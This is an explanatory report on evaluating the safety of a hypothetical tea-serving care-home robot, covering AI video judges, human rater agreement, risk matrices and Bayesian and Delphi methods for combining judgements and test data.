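If an AI judge got a tenth of its verdicts wrong, for successes and failures alike, policies that succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time would appear to succeed 74%, 50% and 26% of the time. With enough rollouts, the judge would still rank the policies correctly, and the apparent success rates would correlate perfectly with the true ones, despite the wrong verdicts.

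This doesn't work for severe harm, because severe harm is rare. Suppose robot A severely harms someone in one handover in 1,000 and robot B in two. A judge catches 34% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless handovers, which is generous, since Claude mislabelled up to 7% of the harmless videos. In 100,000 handovers, it would report:

- robot A: 34 real cases + 999 false alarms = 1,033
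- robot B: 68 real cases + 998 false alarms = 1,066

Robot B is twice as dangerous as robot A, but the judge's total for it is only 3% higher. People would have to watch more than a thousand clips of robot A to find the 34 real cases the judge flagged, and they would still miss the 66 it didn't flag.

Success is also easier to see than harm. The cup is usually still in the resident's hand in the last frame, whereas a blow to the face may happen entirely between two frames. The instruction also defines what counts as success, while the severity of a spill depends on how hot the tea is and who it lands on. GPT-5 only had to answer whether the robot succeeded, so the 0.983 figure is not evidence that it could have graded harm.

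### Teaching and testing a sense of danger

A judge that can recognise danger before anyone gets hurt would be more useful than one that grades the result. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models can do this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first benchmark, which was made from American hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices. An AI model turned the reports into short scenarios, and other models edited hazards into the photographs, such as a small child standing next to the robot. The models being tested had to judge whether an instruction would be undesirable in a given situation.

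People voted on the right answers for only a small part of the collection, which has about 2.9 million instructions and 1,140 human labels, all in the test set. The best-performing model, which used a written set of safety rules, agreed with people's answers 84.3% of the time. "Undesirable" is broader than "dangerous", so some of the agreement may concern manners rather than danger.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a smaller and more carefully labelled successor. Five people labelled each of its 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, and the researchers dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much. For each video, at least 60% of the raters had to agree, and their estimates of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury had to have a standard deviation below one second.

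Dropping ambiguous items makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that an assessor most needs help with. The 60% threshold has no effect on yes-or-no questions, because at least three out of five raters always agree. If two of five raters thought the robot's elbow had nearly hit someone, the video could still enter the benchmark as harmless, and a model that gave the same answer as those two would lose a point.

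The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They did worse on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped less, and it placed the last chance to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. It may have had an advantage because it helped generate the benchmark, although people supplied the answers.

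Newer models are better at timing. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model finds the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer find the right part of a video, but not for an emergency stop, because a person can walk about 1.5 metres in that time. The model was only 57.4% accurate at sorting video frames into five levels of task progress.

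The latest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests models that direct a robot instead of models that watch one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in July. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, a model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stop the robot when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, avoid tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask a human when an instruction is ambiguous. Asking could help when a tea robot can't tell which resident needs thickened drinks. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that scores whether real robots do what real users want from start to finish over repeated sessions.

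### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

The evidence so far suggests dividing the work between AI judges and people. AI judges can count successes, track progress and rank policies, with occasional human checks. They can also search a year of video for possible harm, as long as nobody treats a search that finds none as proof of safety. People should write the rubric, decide how severe each reported event was, and watch a random sample of the clips in which the judge found nothing.

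The sample would catch common errors but not rare ones. By the 3/n rule, even if people found no severe harm in 300 randomly chosen clips, the judge could still have missed about 146 serious incidents in a year's 14,600 cups. The home would also need force sensors and accident reports.

Human review may also add less than it seems to. In RoboGrade, reviewers could see the AI's labels when they checked them. A reviewer who reads "no harm" before watching a clip may look less carefully, and agreeing is quicker than writing a correction. The 90% of unflagged videos that reviewers left unchanged could mean that the labels were right, that the reviewers trusted them too much, or some of each. If the reviewers trusted them too much, the estimate of 115 faulty videos is too low. The test of the eleven models would also be less reliable, because a model would be marked wrong for noticing a spill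 that both GPT-6.1 Sol and the reviewer had missed.

The reviewers changed the verdict on task completion in more than a quarter of the flagged videos, so they weren't simply approving everything. But a flag gives reviewers a reason to look harder, and the dangerous errors are the ones that aren't flagged.

A team can avoid the problem by having people label the clips before they see the AI's answers, as SafeStage's reviewers did with its automatic evaluators. This takes longer, so the AI judge saves less time. A quicker option is to add some deliberately wrong labels to the ones people review. If the reviewers correct only half of the wrong labels, the team knows roughly how much to trust the rest of the review.

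## How far human assessors agree, and what they miss

Risk assessments depend on people's estimates, and tests of AI judges treat people's labels as the right answers. Both are less reliable than they seem if two competent people would give different answers. The four views differ first on how closely assessors agree. Supporters of measurement expect assessors to disagree too much for their judgements to support a verdict, while those who favour experts or ratings expect them to agree well enough.

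In published results, agreement between human assessors ranges from almost none to perfect. This may be because people agree on whether a visible event happened but disagree on how likely or how serious a harm would be. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, but people are better at judging seriousness than it suggests.

### Analysts who disagreed with themselves

In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six risks at an airbag factory, including noise, tripping, crushing and being hit by a forklift truck. Every analyst received the same descriptions, pictures and videos, and rated each risk on five levels using four matrix-based methods. Five months later, 39 of the analysts repeated the exercise.

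Agreement between analysts on the risk level was below 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, and Carvalho and Melo counted anything under 0.6 as low. The analysts were also inconsistent with their own earlier answers, with alphas between 0.2 and 0.6. Someone whose rating of the same forklift changes in five months can't reliably match a colleague's rating, so some of the disagreement between analysts came from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

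Experience made no relevant difference to how well the analysts agreed. The 28 who had practised in workplace safety agreed about as poorly as the 16 who hadn't, and expertise in these methods didn't help. In the journal version of the study, Carvalho and Melo (2015) advise caution in using such methods at all.

The test covered only six risks, though, and alpha depends on how much the risks differ. With the two simplest methods, agreement on severity was above 80% for three of the six risks, yet the alphas for severity were only between 0.25 and 0.5. If nearly everyone put nearly every risk at the same level, chance could explain most of the raw agreement, as with the tea robot's two assessors. Alphas can therefore be low even when analysts don't answer at random, but these low alphas do mean that the factory's choice of which risk to fix first could depend on whom it asked and when.

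The analysts were somewhat more consistent about severity than about likelihood. A later experiment examined that difference directly and included a robot among its hazards.

### Twenty-five practitioners and one robot

Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, had 25 people who worked in machine safety rate each of four machine hazards on six severity scales and five probability scales, taken from methods already in use.

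In the robot scenario, a robot feeds metal parts to a lathe. While the robot is on standby, a worker wearing hearing protection changes a tool on the lathe with their back to the robot. If the robot's ordinary controller fails, the arm could start up and hit the worker at about 2 metres per second. The tool change takes ten minutes and happens twice a shift. The description listed multiple fractures, concussion or death as the possible harm.

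On four of the six severity scales, every practitioner chose the same level for the robot. On the probability scales, only 33–54% chose the most popular level. The pattern was similar for the other hazards. On average, 83% of practitioners chose the most popular severity level and 49% the most popular probability level.

Some of that gap could come from the length of the scales. The severity scales had two to four levels and the probability scales had three to six, and a longer scale gives people more ways to differ. But the gap is still there between scales of the same length:

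| Levels on the scale | Severity: chose the most popular level | Probability: chose the most popular level |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 86–89% (two scales) | 52% (one scale) |
| Four | 70–89% (three scales) | 47% (one scale) |

Severity was easy to rate because the description stated the harm, so a practitioner who read "death" only had to find the level that mentioned death. To rate probability, the practitioners had to judge how often a controller fails, how often a worker would be within reach when it did, and whether the worker would notice the robot's alarm in time.

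The practitioners found even severity difficult to rate when the stated harm fell between two levels. One scenario involved a driverless factory vehicle that could cause "contusion, simple fracture". On a scale with only "slight" and "serious" injury, they split 40% to 60%. On another scale, 16 of the 25 found the choice quite or very difficult.

So people can agree on how serious a harm is once someone has described it, but they disagree much more about how often it will happen. The tea robot's team, too, disagreed over how often a spill would cause a serious burn, not over its severity.

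### How much depends on the method

Assessors who agree on every estimate can still reach different risk levels if they combine the estimates differently. *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah, 2012) applied 31 methods to 20 hazards. Two teams of researchers chose the inputs separately and then settled the few discrepancies, so the differences in the resulting risk levels came from the methods rather than the people.

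To compare the methods, they converted each result to a percentage of the method's scale. The second of four levels, for example, became 50%. One of the 20 hazards appears to be the same robot and lathe, and the 31 methods rated it like this:

| Risk level, as a share of the method's scale | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| 25–33% | 2 |
| 60–75% | 7 |
| 80–83% | 6 |
| 100% | 16 |

One method gave this hazard its lowest possible rating, while 16 gave it their highest. The method that gave the lowest rating reserves its top severity level for multiple deaths, which a robot beside a lathe is unlikely to cause. Two of the other methods come from the same ISO document, the 2007 edition of the guide to combining severity and probability. One rated the hazard at the second of six levels, and the other at the highest of three.

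This hazard was not unusual, since 16 of the 20 received the lowest level from at least one method and the highest from another. Short scales exaggerate the spread, because a method with two levels can only give extreme answers. A sensible engineer also wouldn't choose a method designed for railway disasters to assess a robot. Still, a manufacturer could try several methods and report the one that made its robot look safest. Assessors can prevent this by choosing the method before making the estimates.

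The matrix itself also introduces errors. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. When severe harms tend to be rare and frequent harms mild, its rankings can be worse than guesswork. This combination is quite common (Eight to Late blog, 2009), and it occurs in care homes, where damp sleeves are frequent and serious burns very rare.

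A small example shows how a matrix can do worse than a guess. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each of them at 0.5. A hazard is low risk if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above and high if both are. The true risk is frequency times severity:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | True risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
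| In between | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| Rare but severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating carries more than twice the risk of the other two. In all three rows, frequency and severity add up to 0.75. Whenever they do, a hazard rated "low" carries more risk than one rated "medium", so the ratings get every such comparison wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

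Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, which is a milder conclusion than the mathematics might suggest. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), matrices are appealing partly because people can use them with little or no data. A team with numerical estimates, such as the tea robot's team, can avoid the ranking errors by comparing the numbers directly, but this won't help if its members disagree about the numbers.

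### Questions that assessors answer alike

Assessors agree much more often when they can see what they are rating. Etherton, Main and colleagues (2008), in *Reducing Risk on Machinery*, had two experienced safety professionals rate 28 features of machines at five companies from 1 to 4. The features included clear labels on the control panel and firmly fixed guards. The two gave the same rating 85.7% of the time. This is raw agreement, so some of it may be due to chance, especially if most of the machines were in good condition.

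In *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system developed policies for a robot that steers an endoscope, a thin flexible camera. The robot had to push the tip through a small hole in a silicone model or along a pig's windpipe. For each of 546 trials, the researchers compared three records of whether the robot had succeeded, usually one from the operator on the spot and two from people who watched the video. All three records agreed in every trial. Reviewers also agreed closely on how long the successful windpipe trials took, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.99.

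The reviewers judged only whether the robot succeeded, which was easy because the tip either passes through the hole or it doesn't. Operators pressed an emergency stop when the robot behaved unsafely, but the reviewers couldn't tell from the video whether anyone had pressed it. Ng and colleagues therefore counted emergency stops as ordinary failures when they measured agreement. One early policy lunged forward so dangerously that the operator stopped it in all 16 attempts. On the success-or-failure scale, it would get the same label as a policy that missed the hole without harming anything.

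A question that calls for a grade tests the explanation better. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to grade videos of robots handling objects on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts considered whether the robot finished the task, how smoothly and quickly it moved, and whether it visibly collided with anything or dropped an object. A single expert's grades had a reliability of 0.88, measured by intraclass correlation. RoboGrade's two reviewers had less detailed criteria but still agreed on 88% of their pairs.

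So people can agree on a matter of degree if they can see the evidence on the screen. The experts in Eval-Actions also had the help of knowing whether the robot had succeeded, which they were supposed to consider first when a case was ambiguous.

The variety of the rollouts helped too. In the set of videos with detailed grades, 37.4% of the attempts failed, so the real differences between rollouts were large. A reliability of 0.88 means that they produced 88% of the variation in the grades, or 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 times as much as everything else put together. Suppose the same experts graded only competent robots, and the spread in real quality halved. The variation from real differences would fall to a quarter, and the reliability would be:

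(7.3/4) / (7.3/4 + 1) ≈ 0.65

The experts would be just as careful as before. Robots that reach a final safety assessment are likely to be competent, so a panel shouldn't expect to get 0.88.

Another result from Eval-Actions supports the use of measurements. Liu and colleagues scored each rollout using physical indicators such as smoothness and time, with penalties for failures and visible collisions. With hand-set weights, the score's rank correlation with the experts' average grade was 0.78. It rose to 0.90 after the researchers tuned the weights to match expert rankings of other rollouts. The typical expert's correlation with the other nine was 0.91. Once experts had shown which qualities mattered most, a formula could therefore rank these rollouts almost as well as another expert could. Measurements seem to replace human assessors most easily on the questions where the assessors agree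 most.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Some of the lowest agreement comes from a study of chatbots. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Their single-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.88 on the same measure in Eval-Actions. Reliability was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood.

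Severity was hard to judge this time because nobody had described the harm, so the psychiatrists had to imagine who might read the response and what that person would do next. One said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A panel that watches a robot's elbow pass a volunteer's eye similarly has to imagine what would have happened to a frail resident.

Comparing 0.88 with these figures exaggerates the difference between the two groups of experts. If most of the chatbots' responses were of similar quality, reliability would be low even among raters who gave similar scores. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by only about half a point. The differences were larger for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than for those that risked punishing ADHD behaviour (0.46), so agreement was worse on one of the most dangerous subjects.

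Some of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists scored more leniently than others. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The gap between the most lenient, A, and the strictest, C, varied by question, so adding the same amount to all of C's scores would not correct for it. The gap was widest on whether the chatbot had made its limits clear, where A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. On that question, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

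The psychiatrists explained in interviews why their scores differed. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable. The average of a 4 and a 2 is 3, which fits neither standard. A developer who saw only the 3 wouldn't know that one psychiatrist was satisfied and the other wanted a specific sentence added.

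The same could happen with the tea robot. One assessor might give it 4 out of 5 because the arm slows down near a face, and another might give it 2 because it never warns the resident before moving. A reader who saw only the average might think both had mild doubts, when one had none and the other had a complaint the manufacturer could fix.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not because of measurement error. The evidence for this is strong on limits but weaker on harm. The paper describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. If the psychiatrists were confused about this too, some of their disagreement about harm came from misreading the scale. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted their own ratings,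 as the airbag analysts did. And because it had only three raters, it shows that experts can disagree this much, but not that they usually do.

### What a whole panel can miss

Agreement does not prove that the assessors are right, because they can all make the same mistake. If ten people watch a video in which the trolley hides the robot's elbow touching a volunteer, all ten will miss the contact and agree that none occurred. Reviewers can also overlook short events in plain view, as RoboGrade's two reviewers sometimes did. More reviewers may catch those events, but only another camera or a contact sensor will catch events that the video doesn't show.

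Assessors can also share hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. If the robot's elbow passes close to a volunteer's eye, the movement may look controlled when the cup arrives safely but reckless when the volunteer is hurt. The experts in Eval-Actions knew whether each attempt had succeeded. That was reasonable for grading overall quality, since completing the task was one of the criteria, but it would be a poor way to collect judgements of danger. A team could instead stop the video just before the outcome, ask assessors how dangerous the situation looks, and only then show the rest.

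Another common error is to let one overall impression determine several ratings. Across the three psychiatrists, scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so Jafari and colleagues suspect that they weren't judging the two separately. A risk matrix needs separate ratings because a likely hazard can be mild, such as a splash of lukewarm tea, and a severe one can be unlikely, such as the robot falling on a resident. An assessor who feels uneasy about the robot may rate both hazards as likely and severe.

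Discussion can also hide disagreement within a panel. If a senior engineer says that the elbow was never a danger, a junior carer who thought otherwise may keep quiet. The minutes will then record a unanimous view, even though the carer only deferred to the engineer.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Teams often try to improve agreement by anchoring their scales, which means describing what each level stands for. This seems to help with severity. In the experiment with 25 practitioners, one scale mentioned "minor injury" in two neighbouring levels, and on average 70% of people chose the most popular level. On the scale in which the researchers had found no flaws, the average was 89%.

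Better wording did not produce the same improvement for probability. The scale without known flaws got 46%, while the flawed ones got 47–52%. The comparison is a little unfair because the better scale had six levels and the others had three to five. But its levels used phrases such as "likely to occur several times in the life cycle", and assessors can't learn from a clear phrase how often a controller will fail. The psychiatrists also had detailed descriptions of every level and still disagreed. Anchors therefore seem most useful when they refer to something the assessor can see or already knows. For example, an assessor can see whether "tea landed on the volunteer" but mostly has to imagine whether "harm is reasonably likely".

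The evidence for training is weaker. Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Their agreement was still poor, but Jafari and colleagues had no untrained group to compare them with, so the training may have helped a little. Etherton and colleagues gave 11 people a workshop on machine risk assessment, with 12 hours of teaching and eight of exercises. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 65% to 74%. Nobody tested whether they agreed more about risks afterwards, and the airbag study gives little reason to expect it, since its experienced analysts agreed no better than its inexperienced ones.

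Hiding which company or system produced each result is easy and guards against favouritism, but it can't make assessors apply the same standards. The psychiatrists didn't know which chatbot they were rating, and the Eval-Actions experts graded without using the policy's identity, yet agreement within the two groups was at opposite ends of the range.

Scoring independently before any discussion lets the team see how much its members disagree. Etherton and colleagues could report 85.7% agreement because their two raters compared individual scores before settling on a joint one. If the raters had talked first, the figure would have meant little. None of these studies tested whether independent scoring makes the final verdict more accurate, but it preserves the junior carer's opinion and takes almost no extra effort.

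After scoring independently, a team can try to resolve its differences, which is called adjudication. This works well when somebody has missed a fact. When the two research teams that applied the 31 methods compared their inputs, they found only a few discrepancies. One team had overlooked details in a description, and the two teams soon reached a consensus. Defining the scenarios carefully beforehand also helped.

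Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped the psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible standard. A long discussion might have produced matching scores, but those would have measured conformity rather than independent judgement. The researchers didn't try adjudication, but their argument is persuasive for questions of value, such as whether a robot must always warn people before it moves. A panel can vote on such a question or refer it to whoever is responsible for the residents. Either way, it should record the losing view and the reasons for it.

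The tea robot's assessors could settle how close the elbow came to the volunteer's eye through adjudication, by reviewing the video or measuring the distance. Discussion would help less with the nurse's estimate that 2 spills in 20 cause a serious burn. She and her colleagues might agree on 1 in 20 or on 2 in 20, but without data on burns in frail people, their agreement wouldn't make either figure more likely to be right.

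## Ways of combining judgements and measurements into one verdict

A panel has to give the care home a verdict even when its members can't agree. If the measurements look good but one assessor is worried, the verdict depends on the rule the team uses to combine the two, and a robot that passes under one rule could fail under another.

Suppose the hypothetical tea robot is tested with these results. In 500 test handovers, no contact exceeded the force limit, and the robot completed the task in 480 (96%). Three assessors watched the recordings and rated its safety 8, 8 and 3 out of 10.

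The measurements are less reassuring than they look. By the 3/n rule, 500 trials with no contact above the limit are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%, or about 88 such contacts a year at 40 cups a day. The success rate also doesn't show what happened in the 20 failed handovers, when the robot may have left the cup on the trolley or spilled tea in somebody's lap.

### Weighted scores

To calculate a weighted score, the team puts every result on the same scale, multiplies each by its importance and adds them up. Suppose the force tests get 40% of the weight, task success 30% and the average safety rating 30%, with a pass mark of 80 out of 100. The average rating is 6.33 out of 10, so the robot scores:

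0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 96 + 0.3 × 63.3 = 87.8

The robot passes. It would still have passed, with a score of 84.8, if the third assessor had given it 0, so nothing that assessor could have written on the form would have changed the verdict.

The weights also determine how much extra skill offsets a given danger. A rating of 3 instead of 8 lowers the robot's score by 5 points, and a rise of 17 percentage points in task success makes up for it. A developer could therefore cancel out the low rating by teaching the robot to pick up cups more reliably, even if the assessor was worried about its elbow. RoboGrade's penalty score has the same weakness, since a robot that hits someone and then finishes the job still gets 3 out of 5.

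Weighted scores make more sense for choosing between robots that are all safe enough, where a buyer might reasonably accept slower service in exchange for fewer spills. They are also easy to check, provided the team publishes the weights before the tests. A team that sets the weights after seeing the results can choose them to get the verdict it wants. For example, with 20% on force, 10% on task success and 70% on the ratings, the same robot would score 73.9 and fail.

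### Gates

Under a gate, the robot has to meet every safety condition, as Koopman and Widen want for automated vehicles. Suppose the conditions are no contact above the force limit and no safety rating below 5. The robot fails because one of its ratings is 3, and its 96% success rate does not change that. If the second condition were instead an average rating of at least 6, the robot would pass with 6.33, because the higher ratings would offset the 3.

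Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, designed a set of gates for automated vehicles. Engineers sort possible consequences into classes by severity and give each class a maximum frequency. They then divide all incidents into types, estimate how much each type adds to each class, and check that the total for every class is below its limit. For the tea robot, with invented figures, the check might look like this:

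| | Serious burns a year | Minor burns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spills during the handover | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Spills while carrying the cup | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.12** | **0.7** |
| **Limit** | **0.10** | **2.0** |

The robot fails on serious burns, and its spare allowance for minor burns can't offset that. Each type of spill would have passed on its own, so this check can catch a problem that a risk matrix misses when assessors rate hazards one at a time.

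Warg and colleagues do not set the limits, partly because these depend on what society will accept. They define incident types so that the types together cover everything that could happen. Even so, a team that never thought of a resident choking on ordinary tea would have no sensible frequency to enter for "other harm".

Gates can also reject safe robots. Suppose an assessor mistakenly gives a safe robot a rating below 5 one time in 20. With three independent assessors, the chance that at least one does so is 14%, and with ten it is 40%. A gate on the lowest rating therefore gives manufacturers a reason to prefer small panels.

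### Vetoes and mandatory inquiries

A veto lets a single assessor reject the robot. This prevents a real danger from being ignored when only one assessor notices it, but it also lets an assessor who has misread the video reject a safe robot.

When an inquiry is mandatory, a low rating suspends the verdict until somebody finds out what the assessor saw. The team treats the rating as a report of a possible hazard. California's DMV used a similar approach when it kept Waymo's cars off freeways until the company could show that they handled construction zones safely.

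The assessor might point to a handover in which the elbow passed close to the volunteer's eye. The team could then measure that distance in all 500 recordings. If the elbow came within 10 cm of a face in 35 of them, the manufacturer has a fault to fix. Or the assessor may have mistaken a shadow for contact, which the team could check with footage from another camera. Or the assessor may think a robot should always warn people before it moves, which no measurement can settle. The weighted score would be 87.8 in all three situations, even though they are very different.

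The person who runs the inquiry shouldn't be someone who needs the robot to pass. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) distinguishes the decision-maker who signs off, the experts who give their assessments, and the analyst who chooses the experts and decides how to combine their answers. Keeping these roles separate makes the process more transparent but costs more.

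Inquiries also cause delays, and an assessor who knows that a 4 will hold up the project for a month may give a 5. The team can reduce this pressure by collecting the ratings anonymously and letting the analyst ask for the reasons. The case for inquiries rests on such reasoning about incentives, and it would be stronger if someone had compared the rules on real robots.

### Turning opinions into a prior

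Bayesian updating combines opinion and test data in a single calculation. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the tests, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it to fit the results. For a failure rate, the most convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n trials:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

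expected failure rate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Here a failure is a contact above the force limit. An assessor who expects one in 1,000 handovers to fail might choose Beta(1, 999), and a more sceptical one who expects one in 100 might choose Beta(1, 99). Both see the same 500 clean handovers:

| Prior | Expected rate before the tests | Expected rate after the tests | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
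| Beta(1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 | about 10 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 600 | about 24 |

The trials brought the two assessors closer, but the sceptic still expects two and a half times as many failures as the other. It would take 8,900 handovers without a failure to bring their estimates within 10% of each other. Until then, much of the verdict depends on the opinion each assessor started with, though everyone can see how much.

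Ratings of 8, 8 and 3 can't be used in this calculation because they aren't probabilities. The analyst has to ask each assessor how often they expect a failure. Suppose the two who gave an 8 choose Beta(1, 999), the third chooses Beta(1, 99), and each prior gets a third of the weight. A run of 500 clean handovers is about four times as likely under the first prior as under the second, so Bayes' rule reduces the third assessor's weight from 33% to 11%. The combined estimate is then about one failure in 1,290 handovers.

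That result is right if the assessors disagree about how often the robot will hit people hard. But 500 handovers without a hard contact are no evidence about burns, so the result is wrong if the third assessor was worried about hot tea near a face, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

### Using only the part of the prior that an assessor can defend

Using Beta(1, 999) to represent the opinion that about one handover in 1,000 will fail also implies a 9.5% chance that the true rate is below one in 10,000 and a 0.7% chance that it is above one in 200. Few assessors could justify either figure, but details like these can affect the verdict when the data contain so few failures.

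Strigini, Zhao and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to autonomous vehicles. In this version, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". Evidence for the statement might come from simulations, or from checks on a simple safety controller that stops the arm. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

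If there have been no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. A good robot only just meets the one-in-10,000 target, and a bad robot is only just worse than the claim, so clean trials do as little as possible to tell the two apart. The confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here ε is the target, θ is the prior confidence that the robot meets it, and n is the number of clean trials. Suppose the care home wants 95% confidence that fewer than one handover in 1,000 involves a contact above the limit:

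| Prior confidence in the 1-in-10,000 target | Confidence in the claim after 500 clean handovers | Clean handovers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 830 |
| 50% | 61% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 15% | 5,710 |

The 3/n rule, which uses no prior, would require about 3,000. Being conservative about the prior therefore doesn't always mean more testing. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

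The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, so a manufacturer has an incentive to exaggerate it. An independent assessor should spend more time checking the basis for the 90% than checking the arithmetic. This prior also can't support a claim better than one failure in 10,000, however many clean handovers the team records, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing the failure rate is lower than that.

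A single failure greatly increases the number of handovers needed. Suppose the assessor accepts that the failure rate can't be below one in a million. With one hard contact on record, the 90%-confident assessor would need about 7,660 handovers instead of 830. Under the worst-case prior, a good robot is now nearly perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that this robot isn't a good one.

Assessors can also use the method to work out how much old evidence still counts after a software update. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose earlier version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. If an assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Believing that an update to the tea robot is probably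 fine is therefore a weak basis for reusing last year's tests.

Assessors can misuse the method too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst-case prior for "the failure rate is below one in 1,000" differs from the one for "the next 1,000 handovers will go well", and an assessor who uses the wrong one can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from the assumption that trials are independent can have a significant effect.

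Poor records are another source of false confidence. Suppose a monitor decides whether to stop the robot's arm, and the log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions. Two may be needless stops and two may be failures to stop the arm when it should have, but a log that records only "error" doesn't distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Better records require judgement, because when the arm stops and nobody gets hurt, somebody has to work out whether it would otherwise have hit the resident.

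### Delphi rounds

An assessor's 90% confidence may come from a group of experts, whose estimates must be combined into one. The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this without a meeting. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons, and the experts can then revise their estimates. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median, weighting each expert equally.

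Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed experiments on Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with one tie. They were also more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had never exchanged views in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. These counts don't show how large the improvement was. Many of the participants were students, and some of the questions came from almanacs, such as the diameter of Jupiter, so experts who estimate burns may behave differently.

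What the facilitator sends round affects how assessors revise their ratings. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who read each other's reasons changed their estimates less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. If the third assessor learns only that the average rating is 6.3, the easiest response is to move from 3 to 5. If the other two read that the elbow came close to the volunteer's eye in the 212th handover, they can check that handover themselves.

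Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright concluded from research in social psychology that panellists still feel drawn towards the majority and may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status. In a later experiment, reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that group size affected how often people changed their forecasts but not how much the forecasts improved.

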